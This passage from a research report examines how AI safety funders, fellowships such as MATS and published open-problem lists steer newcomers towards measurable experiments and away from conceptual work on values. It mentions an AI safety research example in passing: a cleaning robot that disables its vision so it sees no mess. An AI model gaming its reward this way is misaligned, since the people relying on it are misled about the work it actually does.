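The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has a narrower focus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most are for evaluations, benchmarks and monitoring tools, many of them related to security. The forum, an industry body that now manages the fund, will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks.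 The Long-Term Future Fund's managers instead assess applications on a rolling basis across several causes, including AI safety.

| | What the money is for | Length and size of grants | Published criteria | Published milestone terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Understanding and preventing misaligned behaviour | Usually 0.5–2 years per project; $50,000 to $5 million | Eligibility rules for many areas | None in the call |
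| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from advanced AI | 1–3 years; up to $5 million or more | Six, without weights | None in the call |
| UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* | Preventing dangerous actions by misaligned AI | No fixed length; usually £50,000 to £1 million | Five, without weights | Monthly reports against milestones |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Evaluations and safety tools | No length given; 11 grants share over $5 million | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |

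### Milestones and payment

UK AISI publishes the most detailed terms. It asks applicants to describe their deliverables and timeline in up to 500 words, and it wants "clear, tangible outputs". It normally pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their milestones. When a project ends, the institute reviews a final report to assess whether the grantee achieved all the agreed outcomes.

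The model contract from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a space to list the deliverables due with each monthly instalment. Before they pay, officials must be satisfied that the grantee has delivered that period's work. The contract also cuts the notice for ending a grant "for convenience" from three months to 30 working days. It applies only to projects that DSIT funds, and the other partners may use different terms.

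The probe project would fit these rules well, since its researcher could promise a cleaned dataset in the first month and a baseline score in the second. The value-conflict project could probably meet them too, because the model contract leaves the deliverables blank. A philosopher might agree to supply 20 hard cases one month and an essay on majority rule the next. Meeting the rules would be harder if the philosopher abandoned a principle halfway through the essay and had to persuade an official that this was progress.

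Monthly payment can also help grantees. UK AISI introduced it in one program to replace payment at the end of a project, which had strained smaller organisations' cash flow. According to Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), the institute typically pays a grant in one lump sum, though it may split a larger multi-year grant into instalments that depend on milestones. It also encourages speculative, high-risk projects. A conceptual researcher who had already received the money would have much more room to change direction.

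Neither Open Philanthropy's call nor Schmidt Sciences' sets out milestone or reporting terms, though their grants may still have them. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has described making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones as an ordinary way to reshape a proposal. The calls therefore don't show how closely these funders hold a conceptual project to its original plan.

### Who has time to judge the proposals?

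The same grantmaker made a rough, low-confidence estimate in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker also reported from direct experience that Coefficient Giving's governance team rejected some proposals that were plausibly good enough, or left them waiting, mostly because it had too few people to assess them. That team funds work that is often hard to measure, so a staff shortage doesn't automatically leave a funder with only measurable projects.

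It probably does favour proposals that reviewers can assess quickly. The UK institute's timetable allowed seven days between its deadline and the first decisions, which meant reading over 110 of its more than 800 applications a day, unless staff started early. A reviewer can understand the probe project in a minute, because its dataset, starting score and target fit into two sentences. A minute is also enough to learn the value-conflict project's question and candidate principles, but not to judge whether the applicant argues well.

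FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a stricter response to the same problem. The AI safety research organisation distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy. "Due to limited evaluation capacity", it considers only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, though it plans to launch public calls. The projects it lists mostly concern the robustness of AI systems and automated testing. Nominations save time and can bring in people whose abilities a short application would understate. However, they favour subjects that already have established experts, and there are few such experts in value specification.

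Evaluators' backgrounds matter as well as their number. MATS names two program officers on Coefficient Giving's technical team, which made more than $150 million of grants in 2025. Both list interpretability among their subjects, and one has also done research on robustness. Seven of the 21 areas in the 2025 call concern the internal workings of models, as one would expect if the funder favored subjects its evaluators know. Two people are too few to prove this, but they make the funder's description of its own bias plausible.

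More staff wouldn't necessarily correct this. A program officer on the same team has said that most of the job is getting better proposals, by writing calls, pitching agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards stronger projects. A new evaluator with a background in experiments would probably attract more proposals for experiments. Value specification would benefit more from a hire who can tell a promising study of value conflicts from a weak one and knows whom to ask for proposals.

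### Would written scoring rubrics help?

The former head of an AI advocacy group has criticised five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, for judging most AI governance grants informally. He had spent five years helping to run US grant competitions for homelessness services that used written rubrics to award a set number of points for each outcome. He argues that without a rubric, nobody can check whether grantmakers choose the projects that best serve their mission or just the ones they like. His group depended on donors in the field, so he has a stake in the matter.

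He sent a draft to the five funders before publishing. Several people offered corrections, but he thought none affected his main point. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* gives a partial answer by listing evaluation criteria such as theory of change, track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. Schmidt Sciences and the UK institute publish criteria for technical work. None of the three publishes how many points each criterion is worth, so an applicant still can't tell whether a brilliant idea makes up for an uncertain schedule.

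A rubric could easily make matters worse for value specification. The critic prefers a system that ties points to measurable outcomes as far as possible, and the value-conflict project would lose most of those points. But he also describes a way to score qualities that can't be counted, in which the funder breaks them into detailed parts and several independent judges score each part. For value specification, the parts might include whether the applicant states opposing views fairly and chooses cases that could defeat the favoured principle.

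Averaging the judges' scores would also make selection more accurate. If one reviewer's score correlates r with a project's true value, and reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the average of k reviewers has a correlation of

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r²)

If r is 0.3 for one reviewer, it is about 0.53 for four reviewers combined. In the earlier example of 20 proposals, this raises the expected gain from 0.56 to 0.99, which closes nearly half the gap with the probe pool. The improvement is smaller if the reviewers share blind spots. Using four reviewers also takes four times as much reading time from people who know the subject, which these funders are short of.

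## How do mentorship programs choose mentors, trainees and projects?

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors. Like these funders, its staff aren't experts in every kind of research they support, so they delegate. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects, with staff overseeing each step. A preference for measurable work could influence any of these choices.

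### Advisers choose the mentors

For the winter 2024–25 MATS program, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Its staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and took on the 12 who were available.

Most of the 12 people named several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (keeping untrusted AI systems in check, and attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations or demonstrations of misalignment, five on governance or security, and three on scalable oversight. Two worked on value alignment, two on cooperative AI and one on agent foundations, but because of overlaps these were only three people in total.

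Advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields they knew, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers were a biased sample. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. This is a sensible correction, but when only two advisers work on value alignment, a low rating from one of them can strongly affect the decision.

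Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, yet MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 applicants in that track (29%), so the results don't suggest that advisers simply favoured their own fields. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control (61%) and 6 of 15 in "AI agency" (40%), a track that covers agent foundations, cooperative AI and value learning. Agency applicants were accepted at about the average rate, and at a higher rate than those in interpretability, where many projects have clear metrics. Agency mentors received 10 of the 77 fellows, but MATS doesn't report how many of the 10 worked on values. The acceptance rates also leave out any moral philosophers who considered the program and decided not to apply.

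For summer 2025, 115 researchers applied to be MATS mentors, and MATS brought in at least five more advisers, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the ILIAD organiser who considers theoretical research neglected.

Funders also take part in the process. MATS compares its advisers' ratings to anonymous peer review, with its own staff and primary funders acting as the journal editors. Its donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. A funder's doubts about conceptual work could therefore affect which mentors are available to a trainee, even if the trainee never applies for a grant.

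A commenter writing from MATS's perspective said that the program was increasingly moving from theoretical to empirical mentors, and that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research. The commenter considered this a strength of the program.

### Mentors choose the fellows

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with a shared research agenda. Streams used to do most of the work of reviewing their own applicants, but in summer 2026 MATS introduced a central review before mentors choose.

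The best evidence on how this worked is an analysis dated 10 May 2026. MATS (2026) almost certainly published it, since it draws on internal applicant records and recommends changes for the next round. However, it is unsigned and written in the first person, and MATS doesn't seem to have announced it. It is best treated as a working document, and some of its summaries don't match its own tables.

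The figures in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the 31 parts of the analysis, include these:

| Track selected | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |

Applicants could select several tracks, so the rows overlap. Of the 126 people who got offers, 107 had selected empirical and 36 had selected theory, so at least 17 had selected both. Only 19 hadn't selected empirical. The table therefore doesn't show how many fellows went on to do theory, and the number may well be lower than 36.

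About 6.4% of empirical applicants and 5.2% of theory applicants received offers. Mentors ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the empirical ones. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical ones, and the rest went on a waiting list. This suggests that theory was short of places rather than good applicants. It isn't proof, because applicants who selected both tracks may have been ranked by an empirical mentor.

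Before the mentors saw anyone, MATS had a language model grade applicants' materials. For the empirical track it combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

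One hypothetical applicant is a political philosopher who has taught herself to program. She scores 9 out of 10 for research, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 5 for software engineering, 7 for mathematics and 8 for soft skills.

- Her technical execution is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 7 = 4.9.
- Her experience is distant, so her research grade falls from 9 to 9 × 0.60 = 5.4.
- Her score is 0.50 × 5.4 + 0.35 × 4.9 + 0.15 × 8 = 5.6.

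She would have scored 7.4 with an equally good research record in machine learning. She can't make up the difference by learning to code, because raising her machine-learning engineering score from 4 to a perfect 10 would add only about 1.05 points.

The penalty applies only to the empirical track, where it is reasonable because fellows run experiments. For winter 2027, MATS gives only empirical applicants standardised assessments of technical skill and research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without guidance. After the general application, applicants to every other track go straight to choosing streams and answering the mentors' own questions. A philosopher who applies to the theory track is therefore judged mostly by people who know the subject, provided MATS has a mentor who knows it.

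### What the coding test predicted

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, many applicants also took a timed coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with the ratings mentors later gave those who were admitted.

The comparison with admission uses AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The coding test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But mentors didn't later give higher ratings to the people who had scored better on it, as the correlations between scores and ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

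This is evidence against the assumption that a coding test is more informative to a mentor than a promising essay, but it doesn't show that coding ability is useless. The three comparisons cover only 57 to 71 fellows each, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. Mentors also rated only admitted fellows, and those admitted with poor coding scores probably had other strengths that made up for them. That alone could push the correlation down to zero or below. The safest reading is that extra coding ability brought no visible benefit among admitted fellows.

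The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight, but MATS still tests technical skill. Its winter 2027 process includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants who get far enough.

Other parts of the application don't predict the ratings very well either. The overview says that application features explain at most about 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, but MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 for the three cohorts, and 0.34 is clearly above that limit. The true figure for that cohort may still be lower, because a model with several features and only 67 people will fit some of the variation by chance.

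The square roots of these figures, roughly 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, are the correlations between the best prediction and the mentors' ratings. The earlier selection calculation used invented correlations of 0.8 for probe projects and 0.3 for studies of value conflict. Choosing trainees is thus noisy even in a program of mostly experimental work. The correlation across all applicants could be higher, since weak applicants never received a rating, but the ratings themselves are rough. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and the four scores were so closely correlated that they amount to one overall impression.

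In MATS's selection process, an optional test of research taste was about as good as the main score at predicting whether a mentor would rank an applicant. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that roughly 394 of some 600 empirical applicants in the final stage took the test, which had an AUC of 0.63. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.68 for the main score at the same stage. Nobody yet knows whether either one predicts good research, because the analysis predates the mentors' ratings for that cohort.

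People who know MATS disagree about what mentors should look for in trainees. One commenter argued that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can execute them. A participant from an earlier cohort replied that such people depend on their mentors being right. This person estimated that a third to a half of that cohort's projects were in a single branch of interpretability, and said that strong engineers lacked the skills to judge whether the work was useful. MATS's own figures are consistent with this, since 52% of the presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability. MATS then moved away from the subject, which fits the low share of interpretability mentors it accepted a year later. If the participant is right, a cohort chosen for execution can change direction, but the people choosing the mentors have to make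 that decision.

### Who chooses the project?

The summer 2026 MATS program had room for about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and its streams chose projects in different ways. In the "megastream", a large coalition of empirical mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. According to MATS, fellows then have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, and they start work on their assigned projects in week two. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentor assigns the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In a stream on AI control, the mentor proposes several projects, but fellows can suggest their own.

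Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, adds a trial period. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, only some of whom would continue to the main program. Nanda can see candidates' research before committing to anyone, and that research is probably better evidence than a written application. The trial also favours people who can produce convincing work in five weeks.

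Projects in the theory track are less defined at the start. MATS warns applicants that finding the right formalisation is part of the work. In its agent foundations stream, fellows discuss topics with the mentor and aim to choose one by week two. The mentor expects fit to be roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so an excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit but would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs.

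Two of the streams come close to value specification. One studies what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, and how to tell whether an AI system is one, which is part of deciding whose values count. The other aims to make AI systems better at reasoning about questions with no clear ground truth, such as how language models should behave given how persuasive they are, but it would not answer those questions itself. None of the theory streams is mainly about how an AI system should act when the people it affects have conflicting values, so the researcher on the value-conflict project would have to persuade a mentor whose main interest is something else.

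### How other programs compare

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the most openly focused on experiments of the large programs. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that match Anthropic's research priorities, working on projects pitched by its researchers. They aim to produce a public output, such as a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship.

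Iliad, which runs programs in applied mathematics for AI alignment, is much more theoretical. It selects people for "estimated mathematical strength", according to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). But the fellowship is still short. Iliad (2026) added three cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, reasoning that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. According to Opportunity Desk, a listings site, fellows are expected to produce a research proposal.

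That fellowship grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. PIBBSS (2025) listed 35 possible topics for the residency. Most were mathematical questions about learning or agency, but three relate to value specification: reward and value learning, social choice and voting, and extrapolated volition. Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which is almost exactly the school curriculum problem. Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The call was aimed at people with doctoral-level experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, so few moral philosophers would have qualified.

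They would have a better chance at the PIBBSS Fellowship, which lasts about three months and takes around 20 researchers. PIBBSS (2026) lists ethics among the relevant fields. Applicants don't need a project in advance because they develop one during the interviews.

ValuesLab's *Student Research Fellowship at the Intersection of AI, Values, and Philosophy* matches the subject of value specification most closely. It accepts almost any kind of work, including a paper, a model or a codebase, but is open only to undergraduates and master's students. It pays $2,500 for a semester, while a fellow in the autumn 2026 program at MATS (2026) receives $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

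| Program | Length | Subject | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Seven tracks, from experiments to policy | In the theory track, a paper, report, conceptual write-up or formal result |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Experiments on AI safety | A public output, such as a paper |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11–14 weeks | Applied mathematics for alignment | A research proposal |
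| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | 6 weeks | Applied mathematics, including social choice | A research proposal |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | About 3 months | AI safety drawing on other fields, including ethics | A presentation at a final symposium |
| ValuesLab | One semester | AI, values and philosophy | Open |

The programs cover very different subjects, but all are short, with main terms of six weeks to about four months. Those that welcome theory or philosophy mostly relax the requirements for what trainees produce instead of giving them more time.

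### What can a trainee do in ten to twelve weeks?

Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours. That is nearly half of the six-month probe project, enough to build a baseline and perhaps measurably improve on it. It is about 8% of the three-year value-conflict project, which might be enough to test one principle on some hard cases but not to show whether the principle was worth studying.

A research proposal suits a short program because a participant can finish one in six weeks, even if the research itself will take years. The residency was designed to lead into applications to Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and other funders for a further 6 to 24 months of support. This leaves the difficult task of judging conceptual work to funders, some of whom admit that they lack the expertise.

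MATS's extension addresses this more directly, because a fellow who gets the full 12 months has well over a year in total, which is a reasonable amount of time for conceptual work. To get an extension, fellows need their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what they produced in the main program, which MATS (2026) says has usually meant a research plan and a poster. The reviewers can't draw on the mentor's weekly meetings with a trainee, so a philosopher whose principle failed has to show on the poster why the failure is interesting. In its review of the summer 2023 program, MATS considered the impact of a fellow's research hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the program, well after the extension is decided.

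The hurdle isn't especially high, since about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, but it may still affect what they choose to work on at the start. One MATS mentor has observed that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, legible projects benefit the fellows' careers most. This mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety and produced a few blog posts. The mentor believed this had led to deeper work later, though the effect was hard to identify precisely. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend their time the same way.

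Places for open-ended research seem hard to find. One applicant, who was new to the field and had no doctorate or coding skills, wrote of wanting a stream that involved thinking, writing and being challenged until a thesis worth pursuing emerged. Most mentors seemed to the applicant to want to test very specific hypotheses, and the applicant was unsure about applying. The count of 2,203 applicants doesn't include people who decide not to apply.

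## How do lists of open problems shape what newcomers work on?

A newcomer who can't find a mentor can still pick a project from a published list of open problems. A problem suits a beginner if it is bounded, takes few resources and little background reading to try, and has a way to tell whether the attempt worked. Some of these features also make a project legible to funders, because a newcomer working alone and a funder both have to judge results without expert help.

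### From a vague worry to a vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned worries about accidents with AI systems into five research problems. They thought discussing extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, could become needlessly speculative, so they chose problems "ready for experimentation today". Most of their examples involve a fictional office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase that is in the way of its quickest route (a negative side effect), or disable its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The other three problems are supervising the robot when frequent careful checks are impractical, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

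The entry on side effects gets from a worry to a task in four steps:

1. A designer who rewards an agent for one task implicitly tells it that nothing else matters.
2. For example, an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list every kind of damage in advance.
3. The designer could instead penalise change in general. The simplest penalty is d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the room and its initial state. But this agent would also resist changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying something heavy.
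4. To test such a penalty, a researcher builds a toy environment where the agent has to move a block past a lot of vases. Nobody tells the agent to avoid them, and their layout changes in every episode. The researcher checks whether the agent learns to leave them alone.

A beginner could probably do the fourth step on an ordinary computer. Amodei and colleagues see that step as a starting point and ultimately want a penalty that works in completely new applications.

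The experiment also leaves out part of the original problem. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for not harming other people's interests, and note that there's no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In the toy environment, the researcher has already decided that the vases should survive. That is reasonable because hardly anyone would object, but a project about parents who disagree over a school curriculum would lose its subject if the researcher settled the disagreement in advance.

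### Lists for beginners and lists for specialists

Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is more directly aimed at newcomers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a neural network has learned. Nanda rates each problem by difficulty:

- A: a good first problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation;
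- B: approachable for beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks;
- C: harder or less clearly defined, perhaps a two- or three-month internship project;
- D: ambitious, but only a rough idea that the researcher would have to scope.

One problem on Nanda's list is to work out how a very small language model adds five-digit numbers. The model takes little compute to run, the right answer to every sum is known, and Nanda supplies a software library and a guide to the background. Nanda says that such problems are easier because they have a clear ground truth, but also less useful. Nanda openly favours problems where beginners can most easily make progress, and warns that the list leaves out many important ones that are less concrete. A reader who assumes the list covers the whole field will miss that warning. Nanda also tells beginners to count a failed project as a success if they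 learned from it, which is a reason to value these problems even when the results don't matter much.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is for researchers who want to do work now that AI developers will find useful later. Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they considered important, and calls the result a "tasting menu" rather than a complete list. Most entries call for experiments on topics such as monitoring models, testing their defences and checking whether their written reasoning is honest. Anthropic also includes some questions about measuring alignment that it describes as subtle and often ill-defined, so problems didn't need a clear metric to be included.

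Values get little space on this list. Anthropic asks how a model's persona affects its behaviour, but not which persona it should have. In the section on supervising very capable systems, it considers cases where experts disagree about the right answer but agree that an objectively correct one exists. Disputes about values might not meet that condition, as when parents disagree about religion.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cover the same field as Nanda's list but include problems that are much less tidy. For example, they say that researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which many of them are trying to find inside models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences, so funders help to produce problem lists as well as publishing their own. Open Philanthropy's 21 areas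 and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda also serve as lists of problems, and the funding attached to them adds to their appeal.

### What a philosophical list leaves out

Wei Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) contains several questions about values, including how to distribute the benefits of advanced AI fairly, what correct philosophical reasoning is, and "How should an AI aggregate preferences between its users?" The last is almost exactly the subject of the value-conflict project. Dai first wrote the list as a comment elsewhere and moved it in a hurry. The list has no difficulty ratings, suggested methods or tests of success.

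| | Vases in a toy environment | Aggregating users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Move a block without breaking anything | No particular users, preferences or decisions |
| Cost | A small simulation | Little equipment, but possibly years of work |
| Sign of success | Fewer broken vases in new layouts | None given |
| Background reading | Basic reinforcement learning | At least ten papers, by one philosopher's estimate |

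That estimate comes from a philosopher who had moved into AI safety and discussed the list with Dai in 2025. The philosopher thought a serious attempt at any of these questions would probably take a book, and that other philosophers would still disagree because their basic intuitions differ. The philosopher had seriously considered working on such questions but chose something else for these reasons.

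A better-written entry could fix some of this. Suppose nine families have to choose between a secular curriculum, one that compares religions and one based on a single faith:

- four rank them secular, comparative, faith-based;
- three rank them faith-based, comparative, secular;
- two rank them comparative, faith-based, secular.

If each family votes for its favourite, the secular curriculum wins with four votes. In head-to-head votes, the comparative curriculum beats the secular one 5–4 and the faith-based one 6–3. A beginner could simulate thousands of such groups and measure how often the two rules disagree. That would be a good first project because the task is bounded and anyone can check the result. But it wouldn't show which rule an AI system should follow, or whether the system should hold a vote at all when some families care far more than others. Extra detail makes that question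 easier to start on but doesn't supply a test of success, because the question itself lacks one.

Readers of the 2019 list raised both kinds of difficulty. One suggested adding more detail and links for context. Another thought that philosophers had already taken several of the questions as far as they could, and that asking people to go further would only frustrate them. A third wanted more philosophy in AI safety, but not necessarily more work on values. This reader's list of philosophical problems barely overlapped with Dai's and gave priority to the nature of agency and the assumptions behind debate.

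Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) collects problems that Dai has tried to explain to others, including the worry that human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of people's values. The intended audience now includes funders, company leaders and policymakers. Dai has said in discussion that philosophers might start by making such problems clear to others before trying to solve them. In a few months, a newcomer is more likely to write a clear explanation than to settle how morality should work. But Dai doubts that even the greatest plausible effort would make all of these problems clear to the people who matter.

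### Do lists change what people do?

The 2016 list had successors. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned side effects and several other problems from the list into small test environments. Standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward but failed the tests of whether they did what the designer really wanted. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) continued the work on side effects, and both cite the gridworlds paper. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the original list a "landmark paper" and uses the same vase example to explain side effects.

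There are signs that Nanda's list interested beginners. A reader made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A second tracker has columns for finished projects, current work and requests for help. Nanda also promoted the list, telling the audience of *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that the talk was partly an advertisement for it.

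Dai's 2019 list seems to have had much less effect. By 2025, a few philosophers had told Dai that it was helpful or that they might work on some of its problems, but Dai knew of no concrete follow-up. Many pages that link to it are other lists, literature reviews and comments. Another philosopher told Dai that people in the field show little desire for this work and probably wouldn't use it without a lot of persuasion. If so, a newcomer who solved one of Dai's problems might still have trouble finding an employer who cared.

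None of this is causal evidence. Amodei and colleagues drew on a sizable existing literature for some of their problems, and the researchers who cite them might have chosen the same subjects anyway. Nanda also mentors, teaches and writes software, so it's hard to separate the list's influence from that of the other work. Dai's list differs from the other two in audience and effort as well as subject. A list's publisher could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of several equally promising problems to describe in detail and counting the projects on each.

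### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the list of 200 problems saying it was out of date, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from them. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each latent will match a concept people can understand.

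A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, the fᵢ are the latents, and λ sets how strongly training favours latents near zero. This gives researchers two numbers to improve, the reconstruction error and the sparsity. Neither directly measures whether the latents match the model's own concepts or are useful for anything.

SAEs became very popular. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written in early 2025, two researchers in Nanda's MATS stream called them "the hot topic" of the previous year and a half. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), had appeared by March 2025. The large share of interpretability projects at MATS in winter 2023–24 is consistent with this popularity, but MATS's figures don't show how many were about SAEs, so it is unclear how much work newcomers did on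 them.

Doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were growing by then. Sharkey and colleagues reported that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. They also questioned whether sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with simple standard methods and found no consistent advantage for SAEs.

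In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safety rules). They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen.

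An ordinary linear probe, similar to the deception probe described earlier, classified even the new examples almost perfectly. A classifier that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team find misleading patterns in its data, though simpler methods might have found them too.

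The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in it. It didn't dismiss SAEs, and said its own results wouldn't have been enough without similar findings from other groups. Nanda was a co-author, and the note that called SAEs one of the more interesting areas had come out only eight months earlier.

Later work supports the doubts about the metrics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. In the conference version, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. This would be a low q in the earlier selection calculation.

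### Herding or correction?

Some evidence suggests herding, in which people choose a topic because others have chosen it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks before it, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* complains that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods. Researchers mainly interested in whether SAEs worked would probably have made those comparisons sooner. But popularity alone doesn't prove herding, because many people could have independently decided that a promising new tool was worth trying.

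The exit looks more like a healthy correction. It took less than two years, and trainees helped bring it about. Kantamneni and Engels did their probing work in Nanda's MATS stream and reported much more negative results than they had posted a few months earlier. This is a point in favour of training newcomers on measurable projects, since the two learned to test a popular method and were willing to publish evidence against it.

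Some people may have left because of fashion too. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* reports that others were saying SAEs don't work, implying it was time to work on something else, and calls this an overcorrection. None of these sources asked newcomers why they took up SAEs or why they stopped, so it is unclear how much of either movement was herding.

The correction depended on researchers replacing the usual metrics with a practical task and a strong competing method. Value specification has few tests like that. A popular theory of how to weigh users' preferences could last much longer, because nobody could show that a linear probe outperforms it.

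The correction also didn't obviously free anyone to work on values. DeepMind's team planned to move to comparing models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer. All of these can be studied by experiment, so newcomers who followed the team would have switched from one set of measurable projects to another.

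## What do AI laboratories hire for, and what do students learn as a result?

Most newcomers who take up these projects hope to get a job out of them, so what employers want affects what newcomers practise. In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others about the people they needed. It sorted researchers into three types:

- Iterators are strong experimenters, who run many quick tests within an existing agenda and adjust after each one.
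- Connectors link experiments to theory and create new agendas. Most can also design and run experiments.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

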